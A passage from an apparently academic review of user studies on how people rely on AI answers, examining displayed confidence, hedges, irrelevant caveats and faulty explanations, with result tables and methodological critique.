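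Participants used 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of incorrect ones, a difference of about 38 percentage points. They used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, a difference of 16 points. Certainty affected their decisions, but correctness had more than twice the effect. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to either effect.

Warren and colleagues report these averages without separate figures for the mismatched combinations. If the two effects add together, participants would have used about 65% of correct verdicts shown with low certainty and about 44% of incorrect verdicts shown with high certainty. On that assumption, participants usually followed the evidence rather than the displayed certainty. An interaction between the effects could change both estimates, for instance if certainty mattered only when the verdict was wrong.

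About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources, and suggest that reading a document inside the task takes less effort. Participants reported basing 67.8% of their decisions partly on the evidence and 31% on the AI's certainty.

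The setting also encouraged people to verify. In pilot sessions, participants who had to decide whether the claim was true read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's verdict instead, and added a five-minute limit. They also told participants that all the evidence was reasonably reliable, which removed a difficult part of checking.

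The eight claims were spread over four combinations, so each combination had only two, and a single confusing claim could shift the results for mismatched certainty. The certainty figures were also strange. The model correctly rejected the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it, but the display gave this verdict 31% certainty. A participant who read the figure as the chance that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was more likely true than false. Participants who chose "do more research" may have been puzzled by the number as much as they doubted the verdict.

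### Confidence expressed in words

Most chatbots do not display a confidence score, so users must judge the system's confidence from the text. Steyvers and colleagues studied this with 301 people, who read language models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 saw explanations in one of nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths.

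Stronger wording produced higher estimates for all three models tested and for both kinds of question. The Bayes factors for the steps from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" and from "somewhat sure" to "sure" were both above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times as likely if wording had an effect as if it had none.

The manipulation often changed more than the wording. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then share the same velocity. In the long low-confidence version, the stated reason for doubt is that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible because they are stuck together. A reader could mark this answer down for the hedge or for the bad physics. The shortest versions avoid the problem because they contain only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

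Longer explanations also raised people's estimates without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median length of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest versions had a median of 9. Participants gave a correct answer a higher estimate than an incorrect one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, where 50% is chance. The Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no difference between the two. If participants had been checking the reasoning, the longer explanations should have helped them spot wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were relying on superficial features of the text.

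The participants may not have been able to check the model's answers. The exam questions came from a test on which people without specialist knowledge score 35%, and participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the answers. When participants gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%.

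Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's own confidence. They kept only the responses where a participant had happened to see matching wording, such as "not sure" when the model's probability was low. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because recognising that an answer is doubtful does not give people a better one. A study that measures only final accuracy could therefore miss a real effect of confidence on belief.

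### Losing and regaining trust over sixty trials

Participants in the experiments above were not told which answers were right, so they couldn't learn from the system's record. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) used a betting game to study how trust changes when people do learn the outcomes. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence percentage. For each question, they decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned whether they were right.

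The questions were about invented events, such as a painting found in a hidden vault, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. In the ordinary trials, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A player who judged the AI correct only when its confidence was above 45% would have been right on about 91% of trials. The control group, which saw only ordinary trials, learned to read the display almost perfectly and was right on about 92% of trials after the opening stage.

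Other groups saw ten ordinary trials, then five with mismatched confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. Five confidently wrong answers lowered the average bet to 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Five correct answers with confidence between 10% and 40% had a smaller but statistically significant effect on bets. After the mismatched trials, participants earned 4.0 cents per question if they had seen confident errors and 4.2 cents if they had seen unconfident correct answers, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

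Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. The table covers the trials after those errors, when the display was again as reliable as at the start.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to trial 40 | Average bet after trial 40 | Correct decisions up to trial 40 | Correct decisions after trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
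| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

People who had seen five or more errors became better again at judging when the AI was right, but their bets did not return to their earlier level. A single confident error did not reliably lower an individual's bets. When the errors affected only trivia or only mathematics questions, bets fell on both kinds, but more on the affected kind.

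People may have bet less after confident errors because five wrong answers in a row made the AI look less accurate, rather than because its confidence was mismatched. No group saw five wrong answers with suitably low confidence, so the study cannot separate these explanations. The unconfident correct answers are better evidence that people react to the mismatch. The AI was right five times in a row and people still bet less afterwards, so they must have been responding to the display's failure to predict the outcome. But the game revealed the answer each time, so the study shows only that people penalise mismatched confidence when they have that feedback, not that they would notice it on their own.

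A designer could not have foreseen any of this from the expected calibration error, which stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 in every group (the paper prints these values as percentages, but its score ranges imply fractions). Even the ordinary trials were, strictly speaking, poorly calibrated, since every answer shown with 60% confidence was correct. Players managed despite this because the display separated right answers from wrong ones, and they lost money when it briefly stopped doing so.

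### Does confidence decide what people do?

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does Not Fit all*, conclude that AI confidence is the strongest predictor of whether people decide correctly. They reanalysed two earlier experiments in which a total of 242 people judged loan or job applications with help from an AI. In the 1,066 decisions where the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83. Explaining the individual case, rather than summarising how the model works, multiplied them by 1.46. The coefficients imply that people who saw the summary decided correctly about 49% of the time when confidence was low and 73% when it was high.

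AI confidence was less helpful in the live trivia tournament reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), where 23 experienced players competed in teams. For each part of a bonus question, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When a team and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to judge which was right worked little better than chance.

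These results are compatible. Cau and Spano measured how people's decisions varied with confidence, whereas the near-chance result in the tournament concerns how well confidence identified the right answer. A number can be persuasive but uninformative, as it was by design in the wording experiment of Steyvers and colleagues. The near-chance figure does not show whether confidence made the trivia teams switch.

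Differences between the tasks would also make confidence more useful to Cau and Spano's participants than to the trivia players. Cau and Spano's participants saw one model in each task, with confidence estimated by a consistent method. The trivia players drew on 16 systems by different builders, and 90% from one system might not mean the same as 90% from another. One question asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. A system called RodeRunner answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while one called Magicarp gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The team had already said nitrogen and kept that answer, and players who can work out the answer themselves have little need of either number.

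Disagreements are a hard test for confidence because people and the AI tend to agree on easy questions, which leaves cases where one of them is wrong despite having reasons for its answer. Cau and Spano included decisions that people would have made without the AI. High confidence in their data came from the model's own estimates, and applications with high estimates may also have been easier for people, which may explain part of the 2.83. Fregosi and colleagues avoid this problem only partly, since their labels were arbitrary but tied to particular puzzles.

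| Study | How confidence came to contradict the answer | What people could check against |
|---|---|---|
| Fregosi and colleagues | Script | Own reasoning on hard puzzles |
| Warren and colleagues | Selection of real model outputs | Two evidence documents |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Wording unrelated to correctness | Mostly little knowledge |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Script | Nothing before the outcome |
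| Cau and Spano | Selection of real model outputs | The application itself |
| Gor and colleagues | Errors by the competing systems | Expert knowledge, teammates, a second AI |

Across these studies, the AI's confidence seems to influence people most when they have the least evidence to check its answer against. This fits the worked example, in which an informative check limits the harm from a misleading number. However, the experiments differ in many other ways, and none of them varied both the available evidence and the confidence level.

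Cau and Spano's main result covers only cases where the AI was right, so it does not show whether high confidence also leads people into errors. They also examine 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. According to the paper's text, participants copied the AI in 11% to 28% of these decisions, depending on the type of explanation and how much they enjoyed demanding thought. The paper's coefficients, however, imply 62% to 81% for hiring decisions. If the larger figures are right, a low confidence score did little to stop people from accepting bad advice.

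Gor and colleagues also observed a loss of trust similar to the one in the betting game. One AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Its teammates immediately muted it, which stopped it from answering on its own for the rest of the game. As in the betting game, they knew the AI was wrong because the outcome was public.

### Lower ratings and the number on the screen

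People may give lower ratings when confidence contradicts the answer because they detect the mismatch, or simply because they dislike low numbers. Fregosi and colleagues favour the first explanation, suggesting that people intuitively sense the inconsistency. Their participants rated advice with calibrated confidence as slightly more useful than advice with miscalibrated confidence (2.21 against 2.09 on the four-point scale, p = 0.002), without being told which was which.

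The confidence label alone could produce the 0.12 difference in ratings between calibrated and miscalibrated advice. Participants rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87, a gap five times as large. If five of the eight calibrated puzzles and three of the seven miscalibrated ones had a high label, and people rated only the label, the averages would be 2.25 and 2.13. That is the same 0.12 difference, even if nobody noticed a mismatch between confidence and correctness. Correct advice may also feel more useful because people can see that it solves the puzzle. To test whether people notice the mismatch, the researchers would have to compare calibrated and miscalibrated advice that was equally correct and had the same label. This is impossible because correctness and the label together determine whether advice is calibrated.

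A confidence score can also change how people rate things it does not describe, such as explanations. In the fact-checking experiment, people rated explanations at 5.22 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 4.65 when it was low.

The 2024 search study is harder to interpret because it asked participants how aware they were of the assistant's confidence. A participant who sees 20% beside a good answer and realises the figure is absurd could report high awareness because they noticed the figure, or low awareness because they concluded that the assistant's real confidence is unknown. A participant who believes the figure could also report high awareness. Lower awareness in the noisy conditions is therefore consistent with participants detecting the noise, but does not measure whether they did.

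A preference for high numbers would not explain the result either, because high and low levels were equally common in the accurate and noisy conditions.

A more direct test would ask participants after each answer what confidence level the system displayed and how likely they think the answer is to be right. Someone who remembers 20% and estimates 80% saw the number and discounted it. Someone who remembers 20% and estimates 25% probably believed it, and someone who cannot remember the level probably did not use it. Steyvers and colleagues collected probability estimates, and Warren and colleagues asked whether certainty had played a part in each decision, but neither study combined an estimate with a test of what the participant had seen.

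## Caveats about the wrong problem

A low confidence level signals that something may be wrong with an answer, but not what. A caveat gives the reader a specific problem to check for. For example, if the caveat is that a source may be out of date, the reader can look for a date on it.

### Ways for a caveat to be wrong

A caveat implies that a problem exists and affects this particular answer. Readers may also infer that it is the most serious problem, because people usually warn about the worst problem they know of first. Any of these three things can be false.

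In the 2024 search experiment, Łajewska and colleagues grouped problems by whether they arise in the topic, the source, the query or the system. Suppose the system answers the Black Lives Matter question by describing the mass protests and broad public support, but leaves out the opposition. The topic is controversial, so a relevant caveat would be that the answer may give only one side. Other caveats would be wrong for this answer in different ways.

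| Type of caveat | Example | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| True but inapplicable | "Web pages about current events can go out of date." | This page is recent, and its age has nothing to do with the missing opposition |
| False | "The source has a commercial interest in this topic." | It has none |
| General disclaimer | "AI systems can make mistakes." | It fits every answer equally well |
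| Distracting | "Estimates of the number of protesters vary." | They do, but the missing opposition matters more |

Someone who acts on the relevant caveat will open the source, look for another side and find it. If the caveat is about outdated pages instead, they will open the same source, see a recent date and find nothing wrong, and may trust the one-sided answer more as a result.

A general disclaimer appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change the odds that an answer is right. It may remind people to check answers, but it doesn't help them choose which ones to check.

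Researchers and participants may also disagree about which caveats are irrelevant. In the search experiment, one of the noisy caveats for controversial topics was that the question was ambiguous. But a careful reader might think that caveat was fair, because "the US reaction" could mean the government's reaction or the public's. Park and colleagues had independent annotators confirm which value lay behind each reason in their study. A similar test would show whether readers agree that a caveat is irrelevant.

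### Why the 2024 null result is hard to interpret

In the search experiment, noise made no reliable difference to how much participants felt the assistant had helped them see the limitations of its answers. If they had compared the caveats with the answers, one might expect the accurate explanations to have scored higher.

The experiment compared relevant with irrelevant caveats only for flawed answers. Correct answers with accurate explanations had no caveat, so for correct answers the experiment tested the effect of having a caveat rather than the effect of its relevance. The results of the two comparisons should depend on how participants used the caveats.

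| What participants do with caveats | Correct answers: irrelevant caveat compared with none | Flawed answers: irrelevant caveat compared with relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Don't read them | Same rating | Same rating |
| Take them at face value | Higher rating | Same rating |
| Check them and dismiss the irrelevant ones | Same rating | Lower rating |

If some participants took caveats at face value and others checked them, ratings would rise for correct answers and fall for flawed ones, and these changes could cancel out in the overall average. The swapped confidence levels may have moved ratings in the same directions, since low confidence beside a correct answer also suggests limitations, and high confidence beside a flawed one suggests none.

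The overall null result is consistent with participants never reading the caveats, but also with some believing them and others rightly dismissing them. Separate averages for correct and flawed answers would help distinguish these explanations. Participants' comments show that at least some had read the caveats.

The questionnaire item may also not have measured what participants noticed. Someone who believed a false warning could sincerely report that the assistant had helped them see limitations. Someone who noticed that a caveat was irrelevant might give a low rating because it didn't help, or a high one because it exposed a limitation of the system.

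The comparison between relevant and irrelevant caveats was also small, with 32 people per group. A study that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider fairly large. Participants could have noticed many of the irrelevant caveats without producing a difference that big.

### Hedges placed at random

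A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" expresses doubt without naming a problem. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues placed hedges without regard to whether the AI was right. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most had help from a fictitious "AI system A". The system's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

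One group saw first-person hedges on a random half of the answers, and another saw general ones such as "It's not clear, but". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The table gives the share of answers that participants accepted, calculated from the accuracy figures that Kim and colleagues report.

| Hedge | AI's answer | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
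| First-person | Correct | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person | Incorrect | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| General | Correct | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| General | Incorrect | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Hedges reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and they did not clearly make people better at choosing which answers to accept. Without hedges, the odds of accepting a correct answer were about 9 times the odds of accepting an incorrect one. This ratio fell to about 4.5 with general hedges and stayed at about 9 with first-person hedges.

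The reduction in over-reliance looks more valuable in this experiment than it would with a better AI. A first-person hedge cost participants 3.0 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, random first-person hedges would do more harm than good once it was right more than 74% of the time:

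8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 3.0) ≈ 0.74

For general hedges, the break-even point is about 57%. These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis and because people might pay less attention to hedges from a system they had found reliable. Even with the AI right only half the time, participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between hedged and unhedged answers within either group.

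First-person hedges may also have affected how participants judged answers without hedges. Participants who saw first-person hedges on some answers correctly rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers shown without one, compared with 33.0% in a control group that never saw hedges. Kim and colleagues did not test this difference. If it is real, a misplaced warning can make people more careful with the next answer too, and comparing hedged with unhedged answers in the same session would understate the warning's effect.

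The hedges did prompt some checking of the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In the general group, they spent 2.23 minutes on questions with hedged answers and 1.84 minutes on the others.

The evidence that participants checked whether the hedges were justified is weaker. Kim and colleagues had assigned the hedges at random, but when they asked when and why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 participants who had seen hedges attributed them to the system's difficulty with a particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. The wording implied that the system had a reason, though, so participants who suspected otherwise may not have thought to mention it.

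### A warning that applies to every answer

Some caveats are specific and true but apply equally to good and bad answers. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* (Law, Lo and colleagues, 2021) studied a warning of this kind. When asked why Mississippi has a high poverty rate, for example, the study's simulated system gave a possible cause, low employment. The warning was that the accompanying scatterplot showed only correlation, not causation.

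In the first study, 200 people rated nine such claims from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). An earlier survey had identified three of the claims as reasonable, three as unreasonable and three as hard to judge. Different groups saw the claim alone, the claim with a scatterplot, the claim with a scatterplot and a sentence describing the correlation, or all three with the warning.

| Type of claim | Claim alone | Scatterplot and description | Scatterplot, description and warning |
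|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 1.95 | 2.13 | 1.65 |
| Hard to judge | 0.04 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Unreasonable | −1.44 | −0.26 | −0.55 |

The warning significantly lowered agreement only with the reasonable claims, but it may have lowered agreement with all the claims. Agreement with the hard-to-judge claims fell by more (0.58 points, compared with 0.48), and ratings of the unreasonable claims varied so much between people that the study could easily have missed a fall of the same size. The study therefore does not establish that the warning was a poor caveat, one that made people doubt good answers without changing their opinion of bad ones.

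In the second study, a new group of 200 people saw only reasonable claims, and the warning had no significant effect. Law and colleagues suggest that these participants trusted the system more and therefore ignored the warning. They could also have read the warning and decided that the claims were plausible. The search experiment has the same ambiguity.

Another of their measures helps distinguish between these explanations. At the end of both studies, participants saw a scatterplot of child mortality against an unnamed "Variable X" and rated whether it implied that X was a cause. Common sense was little help because nobody knew what X was. In the first study, people who saw the warning agreed less than those who saw the same display without it (1.02 compared with 1.60), so some of them had taken in its message. In the second study, the warning did not significantly change this rating either.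 People who had read the warning and dismissed it only for the plausible claims should still have been more cautious about X. The result favours the explanation that participants ignored the warning, though a null result can't prove it.

The search experiment had no comparable test. Its researchers could have checked whether participants had read the caveats by asking them afterwards to pick out the ones they had seen.

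### Objections to correct answers

If a language model has to argue against every answer, some of its objections will be about mistakes the answer does not contain. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included such objections in a study that used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who would understand the subjects but usually could not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

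One group saw reasons why each answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect. In one example, the AI gives the right value for an integral. One argument against it is that an intermediate result might come out as −1 instead of 1, which would lead to a different option. The supporting argument beside it correctly gives 1, so a participant able to follow the working could dismiss the objection.

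The other groups saw the answer alone, only the argument in its favour, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering) or a summary of the trace. Palod and colleagues measured how often participants' acceptance was misplaced with a false-trust rate:

False trust = incorrect answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted 67.7% of correct answers and 46.9% of incorrect ones. Since half the answers were incorrect, their false-trust rate was:

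46.9 ÷ (46.9 + 67.7) ≈ 40.9%

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when incorrect | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

The false-trust rate depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on people's judgement. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and participants had accepted the same shares of correct and incorrect answers, the rate for arguments on both sides would have been about 15%. The measure is therefore unsuitable for comparing studies whose AI systems differ in accuracy. It also ignores correct answers that people reject, so someone who accepts almost nothing can score well.

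Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that presenting both sides was the only condition that improved discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. Participants who saw summaries also accepted more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones than those who saw no explanation. The gap between the two acceptance rates was practically the same with arguments on both sides (20.8 points) as with the full reasoning trace (21.0 points).

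The effect of the objections is clearest in the comparison with the group that saw only arguments in favour. Adding objections lowered acceptance of correct answers by 6.3 percentage points and of incorrect answers by 11.1 points, as one would expect if participants could sometimes tell a sound objection from an irrelevant one. But with about 25 people in each group, each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements, and a difference of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests.

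Among participants who reported knowing the answer immediately, those who saw both sides judged the AI correctly 61.5% of the time, while those who saw only its answer did so 80.0% of the time. The irrelevant objections may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgement, even though people who already know the answer should find such objections easiest to dismiss. However, few participants knew the answers, and 61.5% could be as few as 8 judgements out of 13.

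### Isolating relevance

There is very little direct evidence on irrelevant caveats. The search experiment compared them with relevant ones, but among only 64 people, whose sources and confidence levels also differed. The experiments with hedges, the causal warning and the objections all bear on misplaced warnings, but none varied relevance alone.

A better experiment would pair each caveat with an answer it applies to and an answer it doesn't. Suppose one answer is one-sided and another relies on outdated information. Researchers could show each answer with either a caveat about one-sidedness or a caveat about outdated information, keeping the sources and confidence levels the same. The percentages below are invented.

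| Flaw in the answer | Rejected with the caveat about one-sidedness | Rejected with the caveat about age |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 60% | 45% |
| Outdated | 50% | 65% |

The average rejection rate is 62.5% when the caveat matches the flaw and 47.5% when it does not, so relevance accounts for 15 percentage points. If people found one caveat more alarming than the other, they would reject both answers more often when they saw it, and that effect would cancel out in the averages. People who take every caveat at face value, or ignore them all, would show no effect of relevance.

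The sessions would also need correct answers, some with an irrelevant caveat and some with none, to measure how often a misplaced warning leads people to reject good information. Participants should explain what they think is wrong with each answer they reject. Suppose a one-sided answer carries a caveat that it may be out of date. A participant who says the answer leaves out the opposition has found the real flaw, while one who says it is out of date has probably just believed the warning.

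## Wrong reasons given for right answers

Researchers can keep an AI's answer right and make only the reason wrong. For example, an AI might correctly identify a building as Art Nouveau, a style known for curving, plant-like ornament, but give as its reason the building's strict symmetry, which is more typical of Georgian architecture.

This can do harm in three ways:

- Someone who associates symmetry with Georgian buildings rejects the answer, although it is right.
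- Someone else accepts the answer and now believes that symmetry makes a building Art Nouveau.
- A week later, without the AI, that person sees a symmetrical Georgian house and calls it Art Nouveau.

When a person rejects a right answer from the AI, researchers can see the mistake in the person's decision. But a person who accepts the answer for the wrong reason still decides correctly, so researchers who record only decisions would count this as a success. To find out whether people carry the false reason into later decisions, researchers have to test them again without the AI.

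### What a wrong answer cannot reveal

If the AI had wrongly called the building Art Deco because of its symmetry, a participant who disagreed would have been correct whether they recognised the actual style or only distrusted the reason. When the answer is right, disagreeing is always a mistake, and if people disagree more often after a false reason than after an accurate one, the false reason caused the extra mistakes.

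Acceptance is harder to interpret, as it was with irrelevant caveats. People who believe a false supporting reason also accept the answer, so high acceptance could mean that participants checked carefully or that they believed the false reason.

The effect of a wrong reason also depends on what is wrong with it. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reasons that do not fit the AI's answer from reasons that are irrelevant to the case. If the AI correctly labels a building "Art Nouveau" but cites its symmetry, a knowledgeable reader has grounds for rejecting the answer, because symmetry does not fit that style. A reason that fits the answer but is irrelevant to the case gives no such grounds.

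### Logic puzzles with irrelevant reasons

Cabitza and colleagues tested irrelevant reasons on 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. Each student worked on 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated ChatGPT, choosing from four options and rating their confidence in each choice. In one puzzle, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the word that did not belong, on the grounds that the other words were colours. The real reason was that the other words were all names of flowers.

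The AI was right on 13 puzzles, with a good reason on seven and a misleading one on six. It was wrong on the remaining six puzzles, always with a misleading reason. The researchers put nine of the right answers first so that participants would come to trust the system.

Participants were less accurate when the right answer came with a misleading reason than when it came with a good one (p < 0.001). The difference was large. A randomly chosen participant's score with good reasons would be higher than a randomly chosen score with misleading reasons about 79% of the time.

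The paper gives two accounts of this drop that are hard to reconcile. Cabitza and colleagues define an "XAI halo effect" (XAI is explainable AI), in which a bad explanation makes people wary of good advice. They also conclude that participants did not realise the reasons were misleading, because their confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.086). But a participant who was satisfied with the reason about colours would have chosen "flowers" and got the puzzle right, so anyone who got it wrong must have rejected the AI's answer.

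The confidence ratings cannot show that participants missed the fault. Someone who sees that a reason is bad and picks another option may feel just as sure of that option. With only 22 participants, the study could also have missed a real drop in confidence. Another measure supports the halo effect, since participants were more inclined to keep their initial answers when the AI's reason was misleading.

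The puzzles could also have caused some of the drop. The researchers attached good reasons to one set of puzzles and misleading reasons to another, so if the second set was harder, accuracy would have fallen anyway. The confidence experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, had the same weakness.

Cabitza and colleagues also report that misleading reasons harmed weak performers more than strong ones (p = 0.04). They compared the top and bottom quarters of the group, with five or six people in each. They sorted people by accuracy and then compared changes in accuracy, so people who happened to do badly on the puzzles with misleading reasons were more likely to end up in the bottom quarter.

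### Bird photographs and false descriptions

Morrison et al. (2023) studied how experts and non-experts respond to wrong reasons. They recruited 136 people, many through birdwatching and conservation groups, and used a short identification test to sort them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants identified 12 birds from photographs. They answered once for each bird, saw the AI's answer and explanation, and then answered again.

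The AI identified six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and in each set three answers had a correct explanation and three had an incorrect one. One group of participants saw text explanations. For a Cerulean Warbler that the AI had identified correctly, the text mentioned a grey head, which the species does not have. The other group saw three photographs that the AI had ranked as most similar. A correctly identified Nashville Warbler came with pictures of a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. The researchers selected these faults from a real model's output instead of writing them.

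The table shows how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer.

| Participants and explanation | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, text | 89% | 86% | 0.68 |
| Non-experts, photographs | 91% | 65% | 0.01 |
| Experts, photographs | 56% | 40% | 0.10 |

Experts who read text explanations followed right advice at rates of 43% and 50%, but the paper is inconsistent about which rate belongs to the correct explanations. According to the paper's text, the rate was higher when the explanation was correct. The plotted values and the other differences reported in the text imply the opposite.

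False descriptions hardly affected non-experts, but mismatched photographs led many of them to reject a right answer. A non-expert can see that three birds look different from the one in the picture. To find the error in a description of a Cerulean Warbler, they would have to know the species or compare the text closely with the picture.

The mismatched photographs helped experts when the AI was wrong. Experts whose first answer was right kept it 57% of the time when the photographs did not match the AI's wrong answer, and 29% when they did. Morrison et al. counted a set of three photographs as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI had named. When the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, its three "incorrect" photographs all showed Tennessee Warblers, so an expert who had said Tennessee Warbler saw evidence for that answer.

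People therefore seem to have treated a mismatch as a sign that the AI was wrong, whether it was or not. That is often a sensible rule. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives a faulty reason for 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A faulty reason then lowers the odds that the answer is right from 4 to about 1.33:

4 × (20% ÷ 60%) ≈ 1.33, and 1.33 ÷ (1 + 1.33) ≈ 57%

The faulty explanation is good evidence against the answer, though the answer here is still more likely right than wrong. In the bird study, faulty explanations were equally common beside right and wrong answers, so a fault was not evidence against the answer. A participant who had learned from real systems to treat faults as such evidence would have rejected right answers in the experiment without reasoning badly.

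Non-experts' final accuracy across right and wrong advice was 48.8% with correct text explanations and 42.9% with incorrect ones. With photographs, the figures were 49.3% and 36.7%. Morrison et al. print these pairs with the formats swapped, but a shorter paper on the text group alone, *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gives the text figures as 48.81% and 42.86%. Only that assignment produces whole numbers of correct answers for the 28 non-experts who read text and the 25 who saw photographs.

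Morrison et al. also varied how assertive the AI's wording was. Each answer was worded neutrally, assertively (it was "definitely" right because the bird "clearly" had certain features) or tentatively (it "might be" right). The tone had no detectable effect on whether people switched to right advice (p = 0.77 for text and 0.79 for photographs). Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger wording made people think an answer more likely to be right. They asked participants for a probability, which can register a small change in belief, whereas Morrison et al. recorded only whether people changed their answer. Asked which tone they preferred, 31 of the 136 participants in the bird study wanted it to depend on the AI's confidence in its prediction.

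### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

Doctors and medical students also treated faulty text more leniently than faulty images. In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, each participant judged 20 cases in each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, with a text explanation, with a heat map of the X-ray, and with both. The AI was right in 70% of cases. The researchers used the radiologists' ratings to compare the better half of the explanations with the worse half.

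When the AI's finding was right but its explanation was in the worse half, participants were 6.6 percentage points more accurate with text than with heat maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. This seems to reflect participants' greater willingness to agree with the AI in general when it gave a text explanation. Agreeing with the AI regardless of its reasons keeps people from rejecting right answers but also leads them to accept wrong ones. When the finding was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

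Participants judged the AI that gave text explanations to be more accurate than the one that gave heat maps, although all four versions of the AI used the same underlying model. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the assertive, human-like quality of language makes people trust it too much.

Text explanations slowed participants down, from 36.0 seconds per case with the finding alone to 42.8 seconds, so they probably read at least some of the text. But the accuracy of the explanation made no significant difference to the time, which suggests that participants did not stop to investigate poor explanations. They may, however, have recognised some poor explanations at once and saved time by ignoring them.

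The worse half of the explanations includes partly correct ones as well as plainly false ones, so a deliberately false explanation of a correct finding might have a larger effect.

### What people still know without the AI

In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues tested what people learn from wrong reasons. They had 160 people classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants read a description of each style, then classified six buildings alone, 12 with one of four kinds of support, and six more alone. At the end, they described each style in their own words.

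The AI's answers were always right. The language model GPT-4o wrote the reasons for them, and the researchers checked its output. An incorrect reason attributed features of another style to the building's true style. These features were visible in the photograph, so participants could not dismiss the reason just by looking for them, but they could click a button to reread the descriptions of the three styles.

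| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Change from first test, in points | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Answer with correct reason | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0% |
| Answer with incorrect reason | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6% |

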